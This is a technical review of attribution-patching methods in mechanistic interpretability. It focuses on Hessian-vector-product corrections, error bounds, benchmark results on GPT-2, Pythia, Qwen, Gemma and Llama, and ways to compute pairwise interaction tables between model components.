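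The pairs do not capture the effects of softmax. A term's effect depends on the scores at all other positions, and raising a score hardly matters if its attention weight is already close to 1. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms at every position, including those that lower a score, but they have to look for the important competitors by hand.

Softmax also creates interactions between contributions that are additive in the score. If the softened OR gate is read as an attention weight, each patch subtracts 6 from the score whether or not the other is present, so a decomposition of the score would show no interaction between the patches, although their interaction in the attention weight is −0.744.

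## Correcting attribution patching with a Hessian-vector product, 2026

GIM and RelP change the rules by which a gradient passes through particular operations. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, which they published in June 2026 and revised in November, Zhang and Wang keep the ordinary gradient and add the next term of the Taylor expansion. For a patch on component i alone, this term is half of the component's own curvature:

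estimate for i = g_i + ½G_ii = g_i + ½δ_iᵀH_iiδ_i

The correction improves estimates of single effects. It contains no cross terms, so it gives no information about pairs.

### Two backward passes

A head's output in GPT-2 small has 64 entries, so H_ii is a table of 4,096 second derivatives. The correction uses only one number from this table, and a *Hessian-vector product* (HVP) computes it without building the table.

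The program first runs the same backward pass as attribution patching, which gives the gradient with respect to a_i. The dot product of this gradient with δ_i is a single number, g_i. Because the gradient depends on a_i, so does g_i. A second backward pass, starting from g_i and treating δ_i as a constant, gives the derivative of g_i with respect to each entry of a_i. These derivatives form the vector H_iiδ_i, and its dot product with δ_i is G_ii.

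For example, a component's output has two entries, x and y, and the score is x²y. The patch moves the output from (1, 2) to (2, 3), so δ = (1, 1). The gradient is (2xy, x²), and its dot product with δ is g = 2xy + x², which is 5 at (1, 2). The gradient of g is (2y + 2x, 2x), which is (6, 2) there, and its dot product with δ is G = 8. The corrected estimate is 5 + 8/2 = 9. The true change is 12 − 2 = 10, and the remaining 1 is the third-order term.

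The first backward pass can be shared by all components, but the second must be run separately for each one because it starts from that component's g_i. Starting from the sum of all the g_i would mix cross terms into every result. Zhang and Wang therefore count two backward passes per component and prompt. An exact activation patch takes one forward pass per component, which is about half the compute of a backward pass, so correcting every component separately takes more compute than measuring every effect exactly.

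On Pythia-410M, attribution patching takes 0.8 seconds per prompt for all components, and the corrected version takes 2.2 seconds. The extra 1.4 seconds seems too short for a separate second pass for each of the model's 384 heads, but would be consistent with one pass shared by all of them.

### How large the remaining error can be

Let f(s) be the score when dial i is at s and all the others are at 0. The exact effect of the patch is then

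f(1) − f(0) = g_i + ½G_ii + ∫₀¹ (1 − s)·[f″(s) − f″(0)] ds

The integral is the error that remains after the correction, and it vanishes if the curvature is the same all along the path. To bound it, Zhang and Wang assume that the Hessian changes by at most L₃ per unit of distance that the activation moves. At a fraction s of the way, f″ then differs from its starting value by at most L₃·s·‖δ‖³, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the patch direction. The integral of (1 − s)·s from 0 to 1 is 1/6, so

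|remaining error| ≤ L₃·‖δ‖³/6

Doubling the patch doubles the gradient term, quadruples the curvature term and multiplies this bound by eight. The correction therefore works best on patches of moderate size, large enough for curvature to matter but small enough for it to stay roughly constant.

The bound is often loose. On the saturated gate σ(8 − 6t₁ − 6t₂), with only t₁ changing, L₃·‖δ‖³ is 9 and the bound is 1.5, although the score can only vary between 0 and 1. The actual remaining error is 0.111.

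For real models, Zhang and Wang estimated L₃ by comparing Hessian-vector products at the start, middle and end of each patch. The resulting bound held for 82.4% of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 small and 95.0% in Gemma-2-2B. It can fail because three points may miss the place where the curvature changes fastest. In GPT-2 small, the failures clustered in the first layer, where the median L₃ was 0.065, compared with 0.0001 in the last. Early heads have more layers after them that can add curvature to the score.

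### Taking several short steps

The cube in the bound suggests a remedy for large patches. The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal parts, and computes a new slope and a new curvature at the start of each:

estimate = Σ_k [ f′(k/K)/K + f″(k/K)/(2K²) ], for k = 0, 1, …, K − 1

Each part is K times shorter than the whole patch, so its error bound is K³ times smaller. Adding the K bounds gives L₃·‖δ‖³/(6K²). Five steps reduce the bound by a factor of 25 but take ten backward passes per component.

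The table applies both versions to single attention weights, which follow the logistic function when one key changes.

| Attention weight before and after the patch | True change | First-order estimate | One HVP step | Five HVP steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9997 to 0.8808 | −0.119 | −0.0020 | −0.0080 | −0.103 |
| 0.8808 to 0.9997 | +0.119 | +0.630 | −0.809 | +0.097 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | +0.400 | +0.356 | +0.476 | +0.403 |
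| 0.5 to 0.0025 | −0.498 | −1.500 | −1.500 | −0.508 |

For the gate (first row), one step makes the estimate four times larger. It is still 15 times too small because the curvature in the flat region is almost as small as the slope.

The second row is the same patch in reverse. It starts where the curve bends sharply, and the correction applies that curvature to the whole patch, so the result has the wrong sign and a larger error than the first-order estimate. In the third row, the first-order estimate was already good, and one step makes it worse because the curve bends first upwards and then downwards. The last row starts at the steepest point of the logistic function, where the second derivative is zero, so one step corrects nothing. Five steps come close to the true change in all four cases.

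### Results on the largest effects

Zhang and Wang tested the corrections on seven language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They used the indirect-object task, factual completion and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, the model continues a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose a later year. The contrasting input swapped the names in the indirect-object task and replaced one early token with a random one in the other two tasks. The score was the log probability of the correct next token.

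Their main measure is the average absolute error of the estimates for the five components with the largest exact effects, divided by the range of all the exact effects. The table gives this *top-5 error* as a percentage. Integrated Gradients here means averaging the gradient at ten points while moving only one component.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One HVP step | Five HVP steps | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Hessians | GIM |
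|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 | 10.15 | 54.71 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 | 8.13 | 24.75 |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 16.53 | 9.07 | 6.58 | 6.63 | 10.54 | 25.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run | not run | 30.56 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 | 22.22 | 34.07 |
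| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 | 44.41 | 77.68 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, factual | 41.57 | 35.79 | 32.06 | 31.95 | 35.52 | 63.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | not run | not run | 71.35 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | not run | not run | 89.50 |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 | 65.94 | 75.07 |

On the indirect-object task, the correction works well in four of the five models. Five steps remove 84% of the error in GPT-2 small and 82% in Llama-3.1-8B.

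Pythia-410M is the exception, since a single step more than doubles its error. Zhang and Wang conclude that the patches in this model reach beyond the region where a second-order expansion is valid, as in the second row of the attention table. Adding a third-order term did not help either. Using three steps improved the results greatly, with almost no further improvement beyond ten.

On factual completion, most of the top-5 error remains in every model. The paper's headline results show a larger improvement, but they are medians over all components. On factual prompts, the median error of the heads fell from 4.1% to 1.1% in Pythia-410M and from 5.4% to 0.5% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the top-5 error fell by only 4% of its value in Pythia and 14% in Qwen. Most heads have little effect on any given prompt, so the median mainly reflects heads that a researcher would ignore.

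The reduction in error depended more on the task than on the replacement activations. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the median error fell by more than 80% both when the patch set activations to zero and when it took them from another prompt. On factual prompts that swapped one landmark for another, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, the average error fell by 54% in GPT-2 small and 59% in Pythia-410M.

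### An error that finer steps do not remove

Zhang and Wang attribute the remaining error on factual prompts to higher-order curvature. This could explain why one step is not enough, but it doesn't fit the results for several steps.

Because only one component changes here, both Integrated Gradients and the multi-step correction should approach the exact effect as the number of points or steps grows. Yet on indirect-object prompts with Pythia-410M, Integrated Gradients had an error of 17.26% with 10 points and 18.47% with 35. The error of the multi-step correction was 47.48% with one step and levels off near 18% with more. If it fell as 1/K², where K is the number of steps, it would be about 2% with five.

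The factual results show the same pattern. The two methods take different derivatives at different points, but their errors agree to within half a percentage point on all three factual tasks where Zhang and Wang ran both. Both methods have therefore probably converged, but to a value that differs from the measured effect. This may be because the exact patches and the derivatives corresponded to slightly different interventions, or because their results were averaged differently. Whatever the cause, the remaining error of 40% or 60% on factual prompts is weak evidence that second-order estimates fail there.

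### Later layers or the local nonlinearity?

Zhang and Wang argue that attribution patching fails mainly because of curvature in the later layers. They compared the local curvature, that of the function directly after the patched component, with the curvature of the whole network from that point on. The whole-network curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the local curvature had a correlation of only 0.04 with the actual errors. If they are right, corrections for local nonlinearities would miss most of the error.

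For the outputs of attention heads, the error almost certainly comes from later layers. A head's output passes through a linear map and joins the residual stream, so the first nonlinear function it reaches is in a later layer.

MLP neurons allow a direct test. A neuron applies an activation function φ to an input z and passes on a = φ(z). The exact effect of patching z or a is the same, because replacing z with its contrasting value also gives a its contrasting value. The first-order estimates differ, because the estimate for z approximates both φ and the later layers, while the estimate for a approximates only the later layers. If the later layers caused most of the error, the two estimates would be about equally inaccurate.

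They are not, according to Zhang and Wang's own measurements. The table gives median errors in per cent.

| Model | Patch before φ | Same, with HVP | Patch after φ | Same, with HVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 35.2 | 11.7 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 35.4 | 15.6 | 6.2 | 6.1 |

Patching neurons after the activation function instead of before it removes more than four fifths of the error, so most of the error for neurons comes from the neuron's own activation function. Kramár and colleagues patched neurons after the activation function for this reason. Doing so requires no second derivatives and gives smaller errors than patching before it with the Hessian-vector correction.

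The low correlation can be reconciled with this. By the chain rule, the second derivative of the score with respect to z is

φ″(z)·∂F/∂a + φ′(z)²·∂²F/∂a²

The first term multiplies the local curvature φ″(z) by a gradient that depends on everything after the neuron, so two neurons with the same φ″(z) can have very different errors. φ″ at the starting point also poorly predicts how much φ bends over a large patch, as the gate shows. A correlation of 0.04 means that local curvature does not predict the error, but the activation function can still cause it.

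### Is the comparison fair to AtP*?

The query and key correction in AtP* recomputes softmax exactly and uses no local curvature, although Zhang and Wang present AtP* as a local correction. On the gate, this correction gives the true change of −0.119, while five Hessian-vector steps give −0.103. GradDrop, the other part of AtP*, targets paths through later layers.

The experimental comparison has similar problems. On 20 prompts with Pythia-410M, the error for attention heads was 4.4% for attribution patching, 2.9% for AtP* and 1.0% for one HVP step. But these were patches of head outputs, and AtP*'s query and key correction changes only the estimates for queries and keys. Zhang and Wang also wrote their own version of AtP*, which they describe as linearising the backward pass through softmax, whereas the original recomputes the attention weights. GradDrop's scores are used only for ranking,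 so absolute error is a poor test of them. For neurons, Zhang and Wang compared the methods on patches before the activation function, which Kramár and colleagues had avoided.

The comparison is therefore weak evidence about AtP*. A fairer one would patch queries and keys and compare how many exact runs each method needs to find the most important ones.

### Integrated Gradients, Integrated Hessians and GIM

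Five HVP steps take the same number of backward passes as ten gradients along the path. Zhang and Wang compared the two methods on nine tasks and found seven ties and two significant wins for the HVP steps. Both wins were on the indirect-object task and by less than half a percentage point. Their tables are inconsistent for one of the seven ties, the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small. One table lists errors of 23.33% and 32.98%, but the other lists a paired difference of only 0.16 points.

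In theory, well-placed gradients have the advantage over HVP steps. On the gate, ten gradients taken at the midpoints of equal intervals give −0.118, which is closer to the true value than the −0.103 from five HVP steps. An HVP step uses information from only one end of its interval, whereas a midpoint gradient's errors over the two halves tend to cancel.

Zhang and Wang say their method's main advantage is in larger models. They estimate that Integrated Gradients would take about 25 days per task on one GPU with Llama-3.1-8B, while one HVP step took between 2.4 and 28.7 hours. This compares Integrated Gradients using ten gradients with HVP using only one step. With five steps, HVP also needs ten backward passes per component, so the number of passes does not explain why only HVP was feasible. Zhang and Wang's explanation is that the steps reuse curvature information, but the slope and the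 curvature are different at each intermediate state.

Integrated Hessians did worse than five HVP steps on all nine tasks, although it beat a single step on three of them. Zhang and Wang explain that its weights αβ average to ¼, so it adds only a quarter of δᵀHδ where the Taylor expansion requires half. That is true of the second-order part of a diagonal entry, but Janizek and colleagues' main effect Γ_ii also has a first-order part, which averages the slope along the path. For a score with slope g and constant curvature G, the first-order part is g + ¼G and the second-order part is ¼G, which sum to the exact value, g + ½G. The shortfall comes from adding only the second-order part to the gradient at the starting point, not from a flaw in Integrated Hessians.

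GIM had a larger error than plain attribution patching on every task in the table above. It also identified fewer of the most important heads in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 21.8 percentage points. Edin and colleagues designed GIM for joint changes, as Zhang and Wang acknowledge, so its large error on single effects matters only if a researcher uses its scores to predict single patches.

### Head L4H11 and the rest of the ranking

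The clearest practical gain is for L4H11 (layer 4, head 11) in GPT-2 small. This head belongs to the indirect-object circuit and has the seventh-largest exact effect of the 144 heads, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, so a researcher who checked only the top 20 would miss it. One HVP step recovers 39% of the missing effect, raising the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

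L4H11 accounts for most of the improvement on this task. Attribution patching found 14 of the true top 15 heads, 19 of the top 20 and 25 of the top 26, missing only L4H11 each time. With the correction, all three lists were complete. On Greater-Than in the same model, five steps raised the average overlap with the true top five from 70.1% to 83.2%.

The correction hardly changed the overall order of the heads. Zhang and Wang measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, τ went from 0.568 to 0.567 with one HVP step. The largest change they list, for factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, was from 0.719 to 0.734. Estimates for sparse autoencoder features had even less room for improvement. In two layers of GPT-2 small, the correction reduced the average error of about 2,500 feature estimates per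 layer by 81% to 86%, but the uncorrected estimates already had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the exact effects.

### Circuits on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

To test whether better estimates lead to better circuits, Zhang and Wang also scored edges in six model-task combinations from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The table gives the average performance ratio (higher is better).

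| Model and task | Edge attribution patching | EAP-IG | One HVP step | Five HVP steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 1.19 | 1.83 | 2.11 | 2.24 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect object | 0.27 | 1.64 | 1.57 | 1.76 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 1.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 1.28 | 3.29 | 1.35 | 2.15 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.80 | 1.97 |
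| Gemma-2-2B, science questions | 1.43 | 1.60 | 1.76 | 1.94 |

With five steps, the method came first in five of the six cases, while with one step it lost to EAP-IG in three. On the benchmark's other measure, how closely a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, the five-step version was best in four cases. It came last on the indirect-object task in Gemma-2-2B, behind even plain edge attribution patching.

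Better accuracy on single edges cannot fully explain the gains. Edin and colleagues report exact edge patching scores of 2.30, 1.21 and 0.85 for the first three rows. A more accurate estimate should select nearly the same edges as exact patching and so score about the same. This happens in GPT-2 small, but in Qwen the five-step correction scores about 50% higher than the exact patching it approximates. Its remaining errors, or differences in how the researchers ran the benchmark, must account for part of its success.

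### The reliability score

The curvature term also offers a way to detect unreliable estimates. Zhang and Wang define the *reliability score* as the size of the correction relative to the first-order estimate:

R_i = |½G_ii| / |g_i|

A high score means a less reliable estimate, despite the score's name. If the curvature is constant along the path, R_i equals the error of attribution patching divided by its estimate. Otherwise, the two can differ by a factor of up to 1 + α, where α is the bound on the remaining error divided by the size of the curvature term.

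For the gate, the score is 3.0, well above the warning threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang recommend. The actual error is 58 times the first-order estimate, so the score correctly flags the estimate but greatly understates the error. For the attention weight that falls from 0.5 to 0.0025, the first-order estimate is three times too large. The second derivative is zero at 0.5, so the score is also zero and does not flag the error.

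Zhang and Wang tested whether the score could identify bad estimates, defined as those off by more than 50%, across 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.70, meaning that a randomly chosen bad estimate had a higher score than a randomly chosen good one 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the bad estimates, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had bad estimates. The threshold would catch L4H11, which had a score of 1.32.

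The score had a much higher AUC, above 0.97, in every group except the quarter of components with the smallest patches or the smallest true effects. Even a tiny error is large relative to an effect close to zero, so many of the mistakes probably involve components that hardly matter.

### Correcting only the flagged components

Zhang and Wang use this score in a three-stage workflow that runs attribution patching on every component, flags those whose score exceeds a threshold, and corrects only the flagged ones. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, a threshold of 0.1 gave 91% of the full improvement with 26% of the computation. At a threshold of 0.3, the workflow flagged 7.0% of components in Pythia-410M and reduced the median error by 10.1%. It flagged 14.9% in Qwen2.5-1.5B for a 23.9% reduction, and 19.0% in Gemma-2-2B for a 30.1% reduction.

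The saving is doubtful, however, because the score contains G_ii, which takes the same second backward pass to compute as the correction. Adding half of G_ii to the estimate then takes almost no extra compute. The workflow saves compute only if the flagged components then receive a more compute-intensive treatment, such as several steps or an exact patch, or if the scores come from a source that takes less compute. For example, a researcher could compute them on a few prompts and reuse them on others. Exact measurements can serve the same purpose, and Zhang and colleagues report lower errors with a method of this kind than with the HVP variants on Gemma-2-9B.

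The workflow guarantees that, for a threshold τ, the error in the sum of all the separate effects is at most τ times the sum of |g_i| over the unflagged components, plus the sum over all components of L₃·‖δ_i‖³/6, the bound on each one's remaining error. This guarantee covers components patched one at a time, and Zhang and Wang do not extend it to the network as a whole because combining layers introduces mixed second derivatives and factors that can grow with depth. On the gate, the exact separate effects add up to −0.238, but patching both components together changes the score by −0.982.

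## From one component's curvature to a table of all pairs, 2026

For each component, the Hessian-vector correction uses only one second derivative, the component's own curvature G_ii. But the backward pass that computes G_ii also computes the component's cross terms with all the others. N such passes, one per component, therefore fill the N×N table of second derivatives.

### One product per component

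For the single-component correction, the second backward pass differentiates component j's slope g_j with respect to j's own activation. However, g_j also depends on the activations of the other components, and the same pass can return its derivatives with respect to all of them. For each component i, the dot product of this derivative with δ_i is

δ_i · ∂g_j/∂a_i = δ_iᵀH_ijδ_j = G_ij

These numbers form column j of the table. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small therefore need 144 products, compared with 10,296 paired runs.

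The derivation above shows that n Hessian-vector products (HVPs) are enough to fill the table. Zhang and Wang leave the cross terms out of their method because measuring them "would require O(n²) HVPs", but the number would grow with n² only if the program kept one cross term from each product and discarded the rest. Once the backward pass has finished, each of the table's n² entries takes only a dot product of two short vectors. The table is symmetric, so every cross term comes out twice, which gives a check on numerical errors.

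A product takes longer than a patched run, so the time saved is less than these counts suggest. Zhang and colleagues timed both on Qwen3-8B, a language model with 1,152 heads. Running 1,600 exact patches in batches of 16 took 13.98 seconds, and running 400 products one after another took 51.77 seconds, so one product took about as long as 15 patches. At this ratio, the table for GPT-2 small takes a fifth as long as the paired and single runs, not a seventieth. For all heads of Qwen3-8B, the runs would take about 1.6 hours per prompt and the products about 2.5 minutes.

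Exact measurement is faster for small sets of components, up to about 28 at this ratio. The indirect-object circuit has 26 heads, so a researcher who already knows the circuit has no reason to estimate its pairwise interactions. The products save time when the search covers the whole model, where it could also find a backup head that nobody had suspected.

The table takes little memory for heads but more for neurons. One MLP layer of Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons, so its table for each prompt has about 205 million entries, or 0.8 gigabytes in 32-bit precision.

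### Memory and fused attention

To differentiate a backward pass, the program must keep that pass's intermediate results. Attention makes this difficult on long prompts, because a head reading T tokens has a T × T table of attention weights. Language models usually avoid storing this table by using a *fused kernel*, a single GPU routine that computes attention in small blocks and recomputes them as needed in the backward pass.

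*FlashBoB* (Givans, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) reports that PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, has no second backward pass for any of its fused kernels. Computing a Hessian-vector product through them raises an error. In *RuntimeError*, a PyTorch forum thread about this error, one user solved the problem by writing attention as separate matrix multiplications and a softmax. PyTorch's own "math" version does much the same, but it stores the full T × T tables.

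Givans and colleagues measured the time and memory this takes in one attention layer the size of GPT-2 small's, with four sequences at a time. At 4,096 tokens, the math version took ten times as long as their new kernel and used 28 times as much memory. At 8,192 tokens, it needed more than the graphics processor's 80 gigabytes. The new kernel, which computes exact second derivatives without storing the tables, handled 262,144 tokens in a single layer. In a complete GPT-2 small on a larger processor, the math version ran out of memory at 8,192 tokens, while the new kernel still worked at 32,768. These full-model tests took derivatives with respect to weights, but the second pass through attention is the same operation for activations.

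An earlier kernel, from Morehead's *JVP Flash Attention* (2025), also supports Hessian-vector products. At 64 tokens with the usual mask that hides later tokens, it took half the time and used less than a third of the memory of PyTorch's math version. It failed its gradient check at 32 and 64 tokens with a mask that adds arbitrary numbers to the attention scores, so it is safer for users to test it on their own model first.

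Most of the circuit experiments described so far use short prompts, so none of this matters much for them. The sentence about Mary and John has about 14 tokens, so all 144 heads of GPT-2 small have only about 28,000 attention weights. Zhang and colleagues used written-out attention in 32-bit precision.

A researcher can also fill a similar table without any second derivatives, by running attribution patching again with each component j already patched, as in Nanda's search strategy, and subtracting the slopes of the unpatched run. The difference for component i is

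∂F/∂t_i with j patched − ∂F/∂t_i with j intact = ∫₀¹ G_ij(0, u) du

The right-hand side is the average of the mixed second derivative along the edge of the square of partial patches where i stays intact and j moves from 0 to 1. This method works with fused kernels because it needs only ordinary backward passes. On the saturated gate σ(8 − 6t₁ − 6t₂), it came much closer to the exact interaction than the cross term did.

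The gradient difference can also be much worse than the cross term. When we lower the 8 in the gate to 6, the exact interaction is zero and the cross term is −0.088, but the gradient difference is −1.485. Patching j now leaves the gate at its steepest point, and the method extends that slope over the whole patch on i. Comparing a pair's entry with j patched first to its entry with i patched first can reveal some errors of this kind, but not this one, because the gate is symmetric in its two inputs.

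### All components in one product

Starting the second backward pass from the sum of all the g_j takes only one product. For component i, it returns

G_ii + Σ_{j≠i} G_ij

which is the sum of row i, including its own curvature and all its cross terms. A hypothetical table for three components shows how different the row sum and the own curvature can be.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
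| Component 1 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Component 2 | −1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Component 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

Every row sum has the opposite sign to the component's own curvature on the diagonal. Using half of each row sum to correct the single effects would move all three estimates in the wrong direction.

Row sums are useful for estimating joint effects. To second order, patching all three components together changes the score by the sum of the three slopes plus half the sum of the whole table, which is −0.2 here. One product is therefore enough to estimate the joint effect of any chosen group, however many pairs it contains. Also to second order, a component's slope plus half its row sum equals its separate effect plus half of all its interactions, which is what path averaging gives when all components move together.

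Zhang and Wang define their correction by the component's own curvature, but an appendix describes a different calculation. The program attaches to all components at once, computes a "global second-order correction" in two backward passes per prompt, and takes each component's correction as a "coordinate projection" of the result. This projection is a row sum, which equals the component's own curvature only if the component's cross terms add up to zero.

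Their timings for attention heads and neurons are consistent with the joint calculation. The corrected estimates took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, and 2.9 times as long in Pythia-2.8B, which has 1,024. This ratio would grow with the number of components if each one required a separate product.

Other results fit separate products better. The longest run on the models with 8 or 9 billion parameters took 28.7 hours for at most 200 prompts, or at least 8.6 minutes per prompt. Two backward passes should take seconds, though the total may include other work such as exact patches. The correction also reduced the median error for GPT-2 small's heads from 5.1% to 1.3%, which would be surprising if the correction contained large, unrelated cross terms. Zhang and Wang may have used different calculations in different experiments. Anyone who reuses their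 code can check which calculation it performs by computing the product for one head alone and comparing it with the code's result.

One correction step for all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small took 5.8 seconds for 100 examples, far too little time to compute a separate product for each edge. The edge scores therefore probably include half of each edge's interactions with the others. This would help explain why the five-step scores selected better circuits in Qwen2.5-0.5B than exact patches of single edges did, since keeping or removing a circuit involves many edges at once.

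### Separating own curvature with random signs

Random signs can remove the cross terms from a joint product, at least on average. Zhang and colleagues use this estimator, which comes from numerical linear algebra, as an alternative to exact measurements for learning where attribution patching goes wrong. The program gives each component a random sign z_j, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It starts the second backward pass from Σ_j z_j·g_j and multiplies the result for component i by z_i:

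z_i·(Gz)_i = G_ii + Σ_{j≠i} G_ij·z_i·z_j

A component's own curvature always keeps its sign because z_i² = 1. Each cross term changes sign at random, so its average is zero and the mean of the estimate is G_ii. With R independent sets of signs, called *probes*, the variance of the averaged estimate is

(1/R)·Σ_{j≠i} G_ij²

Three components have only four different sign patterns, because reversing all the signs changes nothing. For the table above, they give these results.

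| Signs of 1, 2, 3 | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, +, + | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| +, +, − | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.4 |
| +, −, + | 1.7 | 1.1 | −0.4 |
| +, −, − | 0.7 | 1.7 | −0.8 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

The first line is the joint product without random signs, and the averages exactly equal each component's own curvature. A single probe is very noisy. For component 1, the variance is 1.0² + 0.5² = 1.25, so the standard deviation is 1.12, more than five times the curvature of 0.2. Averaging 100 random probes would reduce the standard deviation to 0.11, while three separate products give the whole table exactly.

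The estimator has the same problem in real models. For each head, Zhang and colleagues divided the square root of the summed squares of its cross terms by the size of its own curvature. On the indirect-object task in Qwen3-8B, the median ratio was 5.8 among 32 heads and 77.2 among all 1,152. Reducing the noise to the size of the curvature takes a number of probes equal to the square of this ratio, or about 34 for the 32 heads and 5,960 for all 1,152. Computing a separate product for each head would take only 32 or 1,152 products and have no random error.

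For a head with the median ratio of 77.2, the root-mean-square cross term is about 2.3 times as large as the head's own curvature (77.2 divided by the square root of 1,151, the number of possible partners). But a high ratio does not mean that the interactions are strong, because a head whose own curvature is close to zero can have a high ratio even if its cross terms are tiny.

Zhang and colleagues used eight probes on each of 50 prompts. With eight probes, the noise for a head with the median ratio is 27 times its own curvature, so the size of the estimate mostly reflects how strongly the head interacts with others. Even so, on factual completion, a correction computed from these probes reduced the error in effects averaged over many prompts by 46%. The heads that cause most of the error may have more curvature relative to their interactions than the median head.

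The same probes can estimate cross terms. If the program multiplies (Gz)_i by z_j instead of z_i, the mean is G_ij and the other entries of row i become noise. In the example, this gives −0.3, −1.3, −1.7 and −0.7 for components 1 and 2, which average to the correct cross term, −1.0. But the noise is about as large as before, so random signs don't make an accurate table faster to compute.

### Serial pairs and the choice of gate

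The cross terms so far describe additive shifts, whereas ordinary patching overwrites activations. The two can give different interactions for serial pairs, in which the earlier component affects what the later one computes. In GPT-2 small, 9,504 of the 10,296 pairs of heads can be serial because their heads are in different layers. The other 792 pairs are within one layer.

A chain of two linear steps shows the difference. Component i has activation 1 on the original input and 3 on the contrasting one. Component j multiplies this activation by 4, and the score is 5 times the activation of j. The patch directions are therefore δ_i = 2 and δ_j = 8.

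| Patched | Score with additive shifts | Score with overwriting |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 20 | 20 |
| i | 60 | 60 |
| j | 60 | 60 |
| both | 100 | 60 |
| Interaction | 0 | −40 |

With additive shifts, the score passes the contrasting run's value of 60 because component j receives both its own shift and the effect of patching i. With overwriting, the interaction has the opposite sign to the two separate effects, as in an AND gate.

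The Hessian can describe overwriting if each dial blends the current activation with its replacement. Let c_j be the value that component j currently computes, including any effect of earlier patches. The blended activation is

(1 − t_j)·c_j + t_j·a_j′

At t_j = 0, the component works normally, and at t_j = 1, the replacement overwrites it completely. In the chain, c_j = 4·(1 + 2t_i) and a_j′ = 12, so the score is

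F = 5·[(1 − t_j)·4·(1 + 2t_i) + 12t_j] = 20 + 40t_i + 40t_j − 40t_i·t_j

The mixed second derivative is −40 everywhere, which equals the exact interaction under overwriting.

The general formula follows from the product rule. At t_j = 0, the slope along dial j is (a_j′ − c_j)·∂F/∂a_j. Moving dial i changes the gradient ∂F/∂a_j, which gives the additive cross term G_ij. It also changes c_j, and with it the distance to the replacement value. For an earlier component i and a later component j, this gives

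blended cross term = G_ij − (∂F/∂a_j)·(∂c_j/∂t_i)

The second term is the later component's gradient times the change the earlier component causes in it. In the chain, G_ij is 0, the gradient is 5 and the change is 8, which gives −40.

A program needs only a small change to switch between the two tables. It computes additive cross terms if it treats the patch direction δ_j as a constant, as Zhang and Wang do, and blended ones if it recalculates a_j′ − c_j from the current activation and differentiates through that subtraction. Both tables take N products and have the same own curvatures. But a researcher who compares additive cross terms with ordinary paired patches may find large errors that the Taylor approximation didn't cause. Zhang and colleagues avoid this mismatch because their exact measurements also add shifts to the current activations.

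The extra term is related to the scores of edge attribution patching, which estimate the effect of i that passes directly to j. If the direct connection is the only route from i to j, the extra term equals minus the edge score. If other components lie between i and j, the term also includes the effect that passes through them. When j is a whole layer, the term is minus the part of i's linear effect that GradDrop removes by dropping that layer.

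The blended table therefore mixes connections with nonlinear effects, so a strong serial connection produces a large entry even if both components are linear. Predicting the result of overwriting two components requires the blended table, but the additive table is better for checking whether the network responds nonlinearly.

### A bound on interactions across layers

The table contains derivatives at the unpatched run, whereas a bound on how strongly two layers can interact would also limit the true interaction for larger changes. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) makes partial progress towards such a bound. Weight-space ablation removes part of a component's output by editing its weights, without a contrasting input. Khemais compares the edited network's score with the score predicted from independent edits, and splits the gap into one term for each edited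 layer and a remainder from interactions across layers. For two edited layers, this remainder is the four-term difference, and Khemais proves that it equals the average of a mixed second derivative over a square of partial edits.

This is the same averaging formula as for pairs of patches. Each dial removes a fraction of what the edit deletes, and the program calculates that part from the layer's current input. The dials therefore work like blending gates, and a linear connection between the two layers is enough to produce a non-zero remainder. The theorem is an exact identity and does not bound the size of the remainder.

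The paper's bound on attention applies to a smaller quantity, the first derivative of one head's output a with respect to the normalised input u_k at one earlier token:

‖∂a/∂u_k‖ ≤ p_k·‖W_V‖ + p_k·‖v_k − a‖·‖W_K‖·‖q‖/√d

Here p_k is the attention weight on the token, v_k is its value vector, q is the query, and d is the number of entries in q. W_K and W_V are the matrices that compute keys and values, and the double bars denote size. The first part covers the change in the value the head copies, and the second covers the change in where it attends.

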